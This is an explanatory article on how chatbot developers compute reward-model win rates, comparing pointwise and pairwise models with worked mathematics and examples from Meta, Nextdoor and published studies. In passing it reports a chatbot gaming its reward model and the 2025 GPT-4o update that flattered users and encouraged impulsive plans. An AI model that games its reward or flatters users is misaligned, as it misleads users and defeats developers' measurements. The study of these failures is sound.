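# Pointwise and pairwise reward-model win rates as measures of user preference in chatbot development

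## What a reward-model win rate measures

Chatbot developers use a reward-model win rate to compare two versions of a chatbot without asking a person to judge either. They give both versions the same prompts, collect one response to each prompt from each version, and run every pair of responses through a reward model, which is another language model trained on human judgements to predict which response people will prefer. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model rates the new version's response higher, so 50% means the two versions are level.

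Reward models come in two designs. A pointwise model scores one response without seeing any alternative, while a pairwise model reads two responses to the same prompt together and predicts the winner. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta used both on the chatbot behind the AI characters of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports that one release won 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from the public but only 43.7% on prompts from Meta's own testers.

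### Preference data

It starts with people comparing responses. An annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads a prompt and two candidate replies and picks one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had no midpoint, so nobody could declare a tie. Most developers then throw the strength away and keep only the winner. (Meta's Llama 2 team fed it into training as a margin. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains.)

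The reply that wins a comparison is only better than the other reply in the pair. Both may be wrong, and the reward model still learns from them.

The instructions given to annotators determine what "better" means. Meta's annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were. Some read finished conversations and judged the last reply, while others chatted with a character and judged two replies at every turn. Nie and colleagues filtered the pairs on differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not learn to favor long or emoji-heavy replies.

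### The two models and their losses

A pointwise model is usually an ordinary language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Write $x$ for the prompt (at Meta, the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation so far), $y$ for a response, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. To turn scores into a prediction about people, developers adopt the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

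$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_a) - r_\theta(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and equal scores give exactly one half. Training then minimises, on average over all the comparisons, the loss

$$L_{\text{pointwise}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. The loss is near zero when the chosen response scores far above the other and grows when the scores are the wrong way round. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

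The name "pointwise" causes some confusion because a model of this kind is still trained on pairs. The name refers to the input the model takes when it produces a score.

A pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses in one pass and outputs a single number $s_\theta(x,y_0,y_1)$, positive if it favours the response in the first slot, $y_0$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{pairwise}} = -\big[t \log \sigma(s_\theta(x,y_0,y_1)) + (1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(s_\theta(x,y_0,y_1))\big)\big]$$

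with $t=1$ if the annotator chose $y_0$ and $t=0$ if the annotator chose $y_1$, so only one of the two terms is ever active. Nie and colleagues put the winning response in the first or second slot at random, which stops the model from learning that winners tend to come first.

Lambert illustrates style with two replies to a user who writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other warmly acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and gives the user permission to rest.

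Suppose a pointwise model scores the blunt reply 0.4 and, in a separate pass, the warm reply 1.6. The difference is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts that annotators would prefer the warm reply in about 77% of such judgements. If this pair were in the training data, the loss would be 0.26 if the annotator had picked the warm reply and 1.46 if they had picked the blunt one. In the second case, training would push the two scores towards each other.

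A pairwise model takes the prompt with the blunt reply first and the warm one second, and outputs −0.9. That gives the blunt reply a probability of 0.29 and the warm one 0.71. If the replies were swapped, a consistent model would output +0.9, but the loss does not guarantee consistency. The model might output +1.4, or it might output −0.1, in which case the preferred reply depends on the order. A pointwise model cannot have this fault because it scores each reply separately. For the same reason, it cannot take into account that the two replies offer much the same advice and differ mainly in tone, which a pairwise model can pick up.

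Reward-model architectures vary more than these formulas suggest. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a pointwise and a pairwise model built at Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, to choose email subject lines. Both models output words. The pointwise model generated "yes" or "no", and the log probability of "yes" was the score. The pairwise model generated "a" or "b", and ranking $m$ candidates took a tournament of $m-1$ calls.

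### Training the chatbot against the reward model

Reward models are mainly used to train chatbots, and calculating win rates is a second use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot diverges from a copy saved before this training, because the score only approximates what people want and the chatbot can learn to get high scores in ways nobody intended.

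Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, which a pointwise model supplies directly. Nie and colleagues therefore trained the chatbot on pointwise scores, then computed win rates with both the pointwise model and a pairwise model. The pointwise win rate uses the same scores the chatbot was trained to increase, and they hoped the pairwise model would detect whether the chatbot had learned the pointwise model's quirks. This safeguard is only partial because the pairwise model, though not used in the reinforcement learning, started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from the same preference datasets. The two models therefore probably share many mistakes.

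### The win rate as a procedure

With $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and with $y_i^{\text{new}}$ and $y_i^{\text{old}}$ for the two versions' responses to prompt $x_i$, the pointwise win rate is

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{\text{new}}) > r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{\text{old}})\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a pairwise model the condition becomes $s_\theta(x_i,y_i^{\text{new}},y_i^{\text{old}})>0$. Either way a hair's-breadth win counts as much as a rout.

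A human win rate is the same share with people as the judges, though in practice other parts of the set-up may also differ. In Meta's human comparisons, the annotator held a live conversation and saw both versions' replies at each turn. The conversation then continued from one of the two replies, picked at random regardless of which one the annotator preferred. The reward models judged replies to a fixed set of prompts, many of which were excerpts from past conversations.

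A bare figure such as "58%" leaves out most of what a reader needs, including which reward model judged the responses and which opponent they were compared with. Two reward models trained on different comparisons, or on comparisons from different months, can disagree about the same responses. The win rate also depends on the opponent. In Meta's human evaluations before launch, the seventh version won 46.2% of comparisons against OpenAI's GPT-4o and more than half against its predecessor.

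The source of the prompts matters as much. Internal traffic consists of conversations that annotators, contractors and staff have with a model under development, often for a purpose such as testing whether a character stays in role. User traffic consists of conversations sampled from people using the released product. Nie and colleagues adjusted this sample by removing near-duplicate prompts, requiring at least 10% of conversations to be first turns, and allowing no single character more than 3%, however popular it was. A win rate on such prompts therefore weights the product's uses differently from the way its users do, though the adjustments are sensible for training data. They did keep the evaluation conversations separate from the training conversations.

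The way ties are counted can change a win rate by more than many real improvements would. Suppose the new version wins 40 comparisons out of 100, loses 30 and ties 30. Its win rate is 40% if ties count as non-wins, 55% if each counts as half a win, and 57% if the developer drops them. Pointwise scores almost never tie exactly, but human annotators often choose a tie when the form lets them, so the developer has to decide how to count ties before comparing the reward model's win rate with the annotators'. If a judge reads both responses at once, the developer also has to report which came first, randomise the order, or run each pair in both orders.

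### Trained reward models and LLM judges

Some of the evidence on automatic judging concerns LLM judges rather than reward models. An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to score or compare responses, without training it specially for the task. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench that instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, disregard the order and length of the answers, explain its reasoning, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. Developers have to test whether the model actually disregards order and length.

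For win rates, the most important difference between reward models and LLM judges is where their standard of quality comes from. A reward model learns its standard from a developer's own comparisons, so it reflects that developer's guidelines and any oddities of the annotators. An LLM judge applies the standard it acquired in general training, steered by the prompt. Reward models also differ in the form of their output. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides them into discriminative models, which output only a number, and generative models, which write a critique or verdict from which the developer extracts the reward. LLM judges are the most common generative kind, but developers can also train a generative model for the job.

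The two surveys of the field differ on whether generative judges or trained reward models are more accurate. Lambert reports that generative judges tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks built for reward models. Liu and colleagues find that in some reasoning tasks generative models typically beat discriminative ones built on the same base model. These findings are compatible, since working through the steps may help more in judging a mathematical proof than in judging a chat about nerves before a presentation. But they mean that a result about LLM judges does not automatically apply to trained reward models, or vice versa.

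### Why developers want an offline number

A win rate stands in for an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new or the current version and compares their behaviour. At Meta, each group typically received 10% of traffic for a week. Nie and colleagues reported two results, each as a percentage lift over the current version. Engagement breadth is the share of measurement periods in which a user engaged at all, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is the total amount of engagement, averaged only over users who engaged at least once. A version that attracts many casual users may raise breadth and lower depth, even as total use goes up.

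Random assignment makes an A/B test strong evidence about behaviour, but developers cannot run many of them. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes the constraint for another Meta assistant: each test uses up traffic, takes seven days to read out and competes for a limited slot, and a typical experiment settles only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to compare. A training run produces many intermediate versions, and an offline score can rank them before any user meets them. Li and colleagues claim only this for their score, and the randomised experiment still decides the launch. Checking offline first is also safer, because an A/B test of a bad model exposes real people to it.

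### Three things called user preference

Developers tend to describe both win rates and A/B results as showing what users prefer. "What users prefer" can refer to at least three things, and a chatbot version can do well on one and badly on another.

A reward model trained on preference data predicts an annotator's choice, and the annotator may not be a user. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. People are also not especially good at reporting their own criteria. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 participants who first said how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Their stated priorities tracked how they perceived the responses but revealed little about which concrete features of the text they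 rewarded in their ratings.

User preference can also mean behaviour in the product. Meta's engineers modelled signals that included whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and Li and colleagues trained a classifier on whether the user came back for a new session within six hours. Behaviour can contradict a judgement of quality. In one of Nextdoor's tests, a subject line written by ChatGPT was more informative than the first few words of the original post but drew 56% as many clicks. A thumbs-up falls between the two senses because it is a deliberate judgement, but only some users choose to give one.

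The last is what the user would endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, judging by their later preferences, still supports how things went. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes revealed preferences, which best explain what someone does, from deep preferences, which would best satisfy their values and commitments. It argues that where the two diverge, developers have to impose constraints that they did not learn from user input. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models this gap mathematically, with users whose inconsistent preferences lead them to spend long sessions on a platform and get very little from them. In that model, whether more engagement leaves users better or worse off depends on how the content changed to produce it.

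*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of the gap in chatbots. The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate. The rate was well below baseline when the transcript showed that a user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted, and these users often expressed regret. The rate stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. The ratings covered whole conversations and came only from people who chose to give them, so the study cannot show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

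OpenAI ran into the problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update looked good in offline evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, but a few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, found that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and began withdrawing it within days.

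## What theory says about scoring one response or comparing two

A pairwise model scores each pair of responses separately, so it can represent patterns of preference that a pointwise model, which gives each response a single score, can't. Whether those patterns affect a win rate depends on how closely people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### From choices to scores

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the model from an old rule in the psychology of choice. Between two options, a person picks each with a probability proportional to its utility. If responses $a$ and $b$ have positive utilities $u_a$ and $u_b$, then

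$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{u_a}{u_a+u_b}$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to". Now write each utility as the exponential of a score, $u = e^{r}$, and divide the top and bottom by $e^{r_a}$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sigma(r_a-r_b)$$

Rearranged, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{P(a \succ b)}{1-P(a \succ b)} = r_a-r_b$$

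A score gap of 0.7 therefore means that about two in three annotators prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2.2 means that nine in ten do.

Because score gaps add up, odds multiply, and the model's win rates for A over B and B over C determine its win rate for A over C. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, which multiply to 3.5, so the model implies that annotators prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time. Real annotators might prefer A to C 65% of the time without being incoherent, but no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

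Bradley–Terry scores work best for items that are compared often. Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for the average chatbot. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$. Developers therefore train a network to predict the score from the text. Sun and colleagues proved that such a network recovers the differences between true scores as data accumulates, provided that true scores exist and vary smoothly with the features the network uses.

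### Scores from different prompts

Take a prompt $x$ and add the same constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to it:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_a)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_b)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big)$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so their data don't determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another. The trained model still outputs scores at some level for each prompt, but almost anything can determine that level.

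At Meta, differences in average score between prompts came partly from conversation length. Nie and colleagues wanted to train on hard prompts, and a common way to find them is to pick the prompts whose responses get the lowest average score. They found that longer conversations scored systematically lower. Picking by average score over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold, though the low scores didn't show that the chatbot was bad at them.

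To fix this, they generated several responses to each prompt and picked the prompts whose scores varied most. This makes sense algebraically, because adding $c(x)$ to every score shifts the average by $c(x)$ but doesn't change the variance. High variance is also easy to interpret, since it means the chatbot sometimes answers a prompt much better than at other times.

Win rates avoid this problem because they compare responses to the same prompt. The average *change* in score between two versions on the same prompts avoids it too. The problem remains when comparing average scores on user traffic and internal traffic, or when tracking an average from month to month while the mix of prompts shifts. It also affects fixed thresholds. When Nie and colleagues collected good responses for further training, they kept the best response to a prompt only if its score exceeded a preset threshold, which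 was presumably easier to reach in short conversations.

Developers could determine the constants by asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tried this with 40,000 simulated comparisons at a time, using an existing reward model as the annotator. They tested each newly trained reward model by having it choose the best of 500 responses, then having the simulated annotator grade its choice. Cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models across six chatbots and two datasets, and helped most when the responses to a single prompt were similar. But the simulated annotator already had a score for every response, while a person may have no stable opinion about whether a good tax answer is better than a mediocre love poem.

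### Mean score, average probability and prompts won

Suppose a developer uses a pointwise reward model to test a new chatbot version on four prompts. The new version improves slightly on three and gets much worse on the fourth.

| Prompt | Change in score | New version wins? | Predicted share preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | yes | 55% |
| 2 | +0.2 | yes | 55% |
| 3 | +0.2 | yes | 55% |
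| 4 | −2.0 | no | 12% |
| **All four** | **mean −0.35** | **75%** | **mean 44%** |

The new version is modestly worse on average. Its mean score is lower than the old version's, and the average predicted probability of preferring it is about 44%, even though its reward-model win rate of 75% suggests a large improvement.

The 75% is the share of prompts on which the model predicts that a majority would prefer the new version. The 44% is the share of individual judgements it predicts the new version would win, which is what a human win rate with one annotator per prompt estimates. So even a flawless reward model can produce a win rate of 75% where human judges would produce 44%. Similarly, if 55% of annotators would prefer a version on every prompt, its reward-model win rate would be 100%.

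One prompt can dominate the mean change in score. A gap of −2.0 measures how widely annotators would agree that the new response is worse, and nearly everyone may agree about something trivial, so the gap doesn't show whether the fourth response was a disaster. Large gaps are also the hardest to estimate. An error of one percentage point in the preference probability shifts the score gap by about 0.04 near an even split, and by more than twice as much at 12%. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of similar quality for this reason.

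### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation of a chatbot that preference data can justify by itself. They ask what any evaluation would have to satisfy. If there is one prompt and each side always gives the same response, the result should rise whenever annotators become more likely to prefer the chatbot's response. And when prompts and responses vary, each should count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that every evaluation meeting both conditions has the form

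$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the chatbot's response, $y_0$ the opponent's response, and $h$ any strictly increasing function.

If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the average preference probability, which is 44% in the example. If $h$ takes the log-odds, the result under the Bradley–Terry model is the mean change in score, −0.35. The 75% comes from counting prompts won, which uses an $h$ that jumps from 0 to 1 at one half and is flat everywhere else. This $h$ isn't strictly increasing, so a response can go from 55% support to 95% without changing the count. The theorem therefore supports averaging the predicted probabilities. It does not support counting the prompts on which a reward model rates the new version higher, which is how Nie and colleagues define their win rate. Counting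 human votes is fine because each vote is a random draw with probability $P$.

A developer can switch from the count to the average without running the model again, because the model has already computed the probabilities. However, the average requires those probabilities to be accurate, while the count only requires each one to be on the correct side of one half.

The theorem also leaves $h$ open, and the choice of $h$ can reverse a result even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three possible responses that score 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One chatbot gives the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best one otherwise, for a mean score of 0.73. A second chatbot always gives the middle response and scores 0.69. The first chatbot has the higher mean, but annotators would prefer the second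 in 50 out of 99 comparisons.

The choice of $h$ may matter less for training. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley–Terry model every version of $h$ has the same ideal chatbot, one that always gives the highest-scoring response. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets with three choices of $h$, and none was consistently best. The final win rate tracked how far training had reduced its own loss. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge that later decided the win rate didn't reliably help. So a developer who trains on scores and reports win rates isn't making an obvious mistake, but the reported figure still depends on the summary.

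The theorem also takes the prompts and the opponent as given, so win rates on user traffic and on internal traffic satisfy its conditions equally well.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose three equal groups of users rank three versions of a chatbot. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each user's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

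A developer can replace chatbot A with C, then C with B, then B with A, and each release wins 67% of comparisons with the one it replaces. After the third release, users have the chatbot they started with.

No set of scores can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time, because that would require $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. Munos and colleagues showed that, given unlimited data, a pointwise model's best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's *average* win rate against the responses in the training data. In the cycle, A wins 2/3 of the time against B and 1/3 against C, which averages to one half, and the same goes for B and C. If the data covers the three pairs equally, all three responses get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A win rate computed by counting which response scores higher then depends on accidental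 differences in the decimals. A pairwise model can learn the three 67% figures separately.

The pointwise model's problem gets worse when the data is unbalanced. Suppose most of the comparisons are between A and B, and C appears only occasionally, equally often against each. The fitted scores are about 0.35 for A, 0 for C and −0.35 for B. The model then predicts that 59% of annotators prefer A to C, when only 33% do. If A had been the rare one, B would have scored highest. Munos and colleagues prove that, in general, whenever Bradley–Terry scores can't capture the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses are in the data. An ideal pairwise model avoids this because it learns each pair's probability directly, though with limited data it will still be more reliable on the kinds of pairs it has seen most.

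They also see a risk for people with minority tastes. In a variant of the three-group example, training on scores produces a chatbot that always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the size of one group makes it switch entirely to another. They would prefer a chatbot that gives each of the three responses nearly equally often.

It's tempting to conclude that a pointwise model at least protects a developer from going in circles. It doesn't. Munos and colleagues illustrate their cycle with nine numbers, the scores that three people give to three responses. Let the columns stand for prompts instead of people, and let one pointwise model assign all the scores:

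| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Version B | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Version C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 2 and 3, and C beats A on prompts 1 and 2, so the 67% win rates form a cycle. Scores rule out cycles among responses to one prompt but not among versions, because the win rate ignores the size of each win. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead lowers the 67% to about 53% here, but the cycle remains. Only the mean score cannot produce a cycle, and it rates the three versions equal.

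Therefore, even if each chatbot version beats the one before it, this is weak evidence of cumulative progress, whichever reward model is used. Testing every version against the same opponent does produce a ranking, but the ranking might change with a different opponent.

How often real preferences cycle is much less clear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work assumes there are no cycles, often to simplify derivations, and that human feedback may not satisfy this assumption. Munos and colleagues cite a long dispute over whether individuals have cyclic preferences. In their own experiment, a large language model compared summaries written by fourteen differently trained models. The results contain a cycle in which ordinary reward training beat self-play, self-play beat an averaged variant, and the averaged variant beat ordinary reward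 training. Each margin was about one percentage point, so the cycle could easily be noise.

### What the pairwise model pays

The most awkward drawback of comparing two responses is that the result can depend on their order. A language model usually reads from left to right, so it processes the first response without having seen the second, then processes the second in light of the first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that shuffling the order during training reduces the resulting asymmetry in the output, but that it remains high.

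To see what this does to a win rate, suppose the output for a pair is $d+b$, where $d$ is the model's real preference for the new version and $b$ is a bonus for whichever response comes first. With the new version first, the output is $d+b$. With the old version first, it is $-d+b$. If the new version always comes first and $b$ is positive, it wins every close call. Randomising the order removes the systematic advantage, but order still decides the close calls, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. Running both orders and taking half the difference recovers $d$:

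$$\frac{(d+b)-(-d+b)}{2}=d$$

That doubles the cost. It also works perfectly only if the bonus is the same in both runs, which nothing guarantees.

A pointwise model needs 16 scores to rank 16 responses, whereas a pairwise model needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair, or 240 if it judges each pair in both orders. The difference is small for a win rate, which involves two responses per prompt, but large when choosing the best of many. A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, as Nextdoor found with its subject lines, but it relies on there being a best candidate. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner is whichever one skips the first round.

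A pairwise model can represent cycles, but the cycles it produces may not reflect annotators' preferences. It might rank A above B, B above C and C above A because annotators do, or because it made a mistake on one of the pairs, and we can't tell which from its outputs alone.

In reinforcement learning, a pairwise model can reward a response only relative to an opponent. Munos and colleagues therefore treat training as a game in which two chatbots answer the same prompt and each is trained to give the response the pairwise model prefers. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a chatbot that no other chatbot can beat more than half the time. For the A–B–C cycle, this chatbot gives each response a third of the time. Such an equilibrium always exists if the model's probabilities of preferring $y$ to $y'$ and $y'$ to $y$ add up to one. An order-sensitive model doesn't meet this condition unless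 the developer corrects it first. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the equilibrium is unique when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot.

One version trained this way won about 60% of summary comparisons against ordinary reward training. Munos and colleagues don't conclude that their method is better, because the two methods used different models of preference.

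### Keeping the cycles and dropping the order effect

Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise. Their general preference model reads one response at a time, like a pointwise model, but outputs a short list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest case, each response gets a pair $(p,q)$, and the predicted log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are

$$s(i,j)=p_i q_j-p_j q_i$$

Swapping the responses flips the sign exactly, so order cannot matter. If $q$ is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $p_i-p_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the pairs for A, B and C are instead points spaced evenly around a circle, each response beats the next, and a radius of 0.89 reproduces the 67% cycle. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of preferences among a finite set of responses, and ranking $K$ responses still takes only $K$ passes through the network. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*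 (2026) builds on this by separating preferences into a part that scores can represent and a part that cycles.

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with cyclic preferences among criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. They liken the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, which is a little harsh because any ranking of three responses in a cycle must get at least one of the three pairs wrong. A model that outputs scores can therefore reach at most 67%, and three of the four results came close to that. Because the datasets were designed to contain cycles, the test shows what each model can represent, but not how much this matters with ordinary data. On a standard benchmark, their model's advantage was 7.4 percentage points with a small base model and 1.3 with a larger one.

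The effect on chatbots is less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots against both kinds of model and had GPT-4-turbo compare the chatbots' responses with its own. After three rounds, the general model gave the higher win rate in all four set-ups, but the lower one in all four after a statistical correction for length. In one set-up, its chatbot won 41.5% against 38.6% before the correction and 39.0% against 40.4% after it. That chatbot's responses averaged 3,249 tokens against 1,969. The general model may have captured subtler preferences, but its higher uncorrected win rates may also reflect longer responses.

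### The defence of single scores

Sun and colleagues defend scoring responses individually, but they don't think this requires the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that a reward model only has to identify the better response, so any scores that put responses in the right order will do. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without using the competing response as input, and use the classifier's output as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs, this method generally did better than Bradley–Terry training, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

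Inconsistent annotations can also be explained without cyclic preferences. In this explanation, each response has a true utility, and annotators make more mistakes when two utilities are close. A cycle in the data may therefore be noise, in which case a model flexible enough to fit it would be fitting mistakes.

This argument is reasonable for training but much weaker as a defence of win rates, because preserving the order of responses doesn't preserve every summary of their scores. In the four-prompt example, if the two responses to the last prompt score much higher than the rest, a transformation could compress the top of the scale and shrink the last gap from −2.0 to −0.3 without changing the other gaps. Every response keeps its place in the order, and the new version still wins 75% of prompts. But the mean change in score is now slightly positive, and the average predicted probability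 has risen from 44% to 52%. A reward model can therefore be good enough to choose responses and still be wrong about which version annotators prefer overall.

The argument also depends on a true utility existing. One may exist for a single annotator with settled tastes, but none exists for the three groups above, even though no member of any group makes a mistake. The experiments can't settle the matter because the simulated annotator was a reward model that assigns a single score to each response, so cycles could only have arisen through noise. General preference models have the stronger case where annotators or users differ systematically in what they want. Where disagreement is mostly carelessness, the restriction to single scores helps by keeping the model from learning contradictions that are only errors. Zhang and Ranganath found a hint of this in their own data. The pointwise model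 was more accurate on a dataset whose annotators had ranked all the responses to a prompt, and the pairwise model was more accurate on one without such rankings.

### When the two kinds must agree

With unlimited data and enough capacity, a pairwise model learns the true log-odds for every pair. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, those log-odds equal a difference between two scores, and a pointwise model trained on the same annotators learns the same difference:

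$$s(x,y_0,y_1)=\log\frac{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}{1-P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}=r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1)$$

The two models then give the same probabilities, and so the same win rate, however the developer calculates it. This holds only if both models learned from the same population of annotators and from data that covers the kinds of prompts and responses in the test.

A pointwise model can misrank two responses even when majority preferences contain no cycles. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. The majority ranking is then A, B, C. But a pointwise model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison follows the average win rates, which are 51% for A and 74% for B, so it scores B above A. A pairwise model correctly picks A over B. If two chatbot versions produced A and B for this prompt, the two models would therefore award the win to different versions.

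In practice, data is limited and both models make errors, so some disagreement is inevitable even if the Bradley–Terry model holds. If the pointwise and pairwise win rates differ on the same responses, the fault could lie in the Bradley–Terry assumption, the data or either model. Agreement is not much more conclusive when both models, like Meta's, were trained on the same comparisons.

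## How a reward model's errors change the win rate it reports

A reward model can give the worse version the higher win rate if its errors favour that version, even when its judgements seldom differ from people's. Frequent errors can still leave the better version ahead if they favour neither one.

### Errors in both directions

Suppose a reward model agrees with people on a share $a$ of pairs, and is equally likely to be wrong whichever version they prefer. People prefer the new version on a share $w$ of pairs. The new version can win because people prefer it and the reward model agrees, or because people prefer the old version and the reward model is wrong. The reported win rate is therefore

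$$W = aw + (1-a)(1-w)$$

With $a = 0.70$ and $w = 0.55$, this gives $0.385 + 0.135 = 0.52$. The new version's five-point lead over an even split shrinks to two points. Rearranging the formula gives the general rule:

$$W - \tfrac12 = (2a-1)\left(w - \tfrac12\right)$$

At 70% accuracy, the reported lead is 40% of the true lead. Errors of this kind never reverse the result as long as the reward model is right more than half the time. An accuracy near 70% is realistic for at least some automatic judges. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that an LLM judge's choices matched human preferences in 68.34% of comparisons.

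Because $w$ lies between 0 and 1, the formula also limits $W$ to between $1-a$ and $a$, or 30% to 70% here. $W$ would reach 70% only if people preferred the new version on every pair. Even a reading of 65% would imply that they prefer it on 87.5% of pairs, so a reading a few points below the upper limit is already suspicious. Meta's reading of 70.7% for one release would be just above that limit if its reward model were 70% accurate.

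If the reward model's errors are not assumed to be symmetric, its reported win rate can exceed the ceiling set by its accuracy. The win rate includes the new version's correct wins and wrong wins, while accuracy includes its correct wins and correct losses. The win rate is therefore higher only when wrong wins outnumber correct losses, meaning that the reward model picked the new version in more than half of the pairs where people preferred the old one. This holds exactly if the developer measured accuracy and win rate on the same pairs.

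### Errors that favour one version

Now suppose the reward model is right on 75% of the pairs where people prefer the new version, but on only 65% of the pairs where they prefer the old one. Its overall accuracy is still about 70%.

| People prefer the new version | Reading with symmetric errors | Reading with errors favouring the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
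| 55% | 52% | 57% |
| 60% | 54% | 59% |

In the top row, people clearly prefer the old version, but the reward model reports a narrow win for the new one. The bias in the win rate is wrong wins minus wrong losses, but accuracy depends on their sum, so an accuracy test would hardly distinguish the two kinds of error.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work with the general formula. If $q_1$ is the accuracy on pairs where people prefer the new version and $q_0$ the accuracy on the rest, then

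$$W = q_1 w + (1-q_0)(1-w)$$

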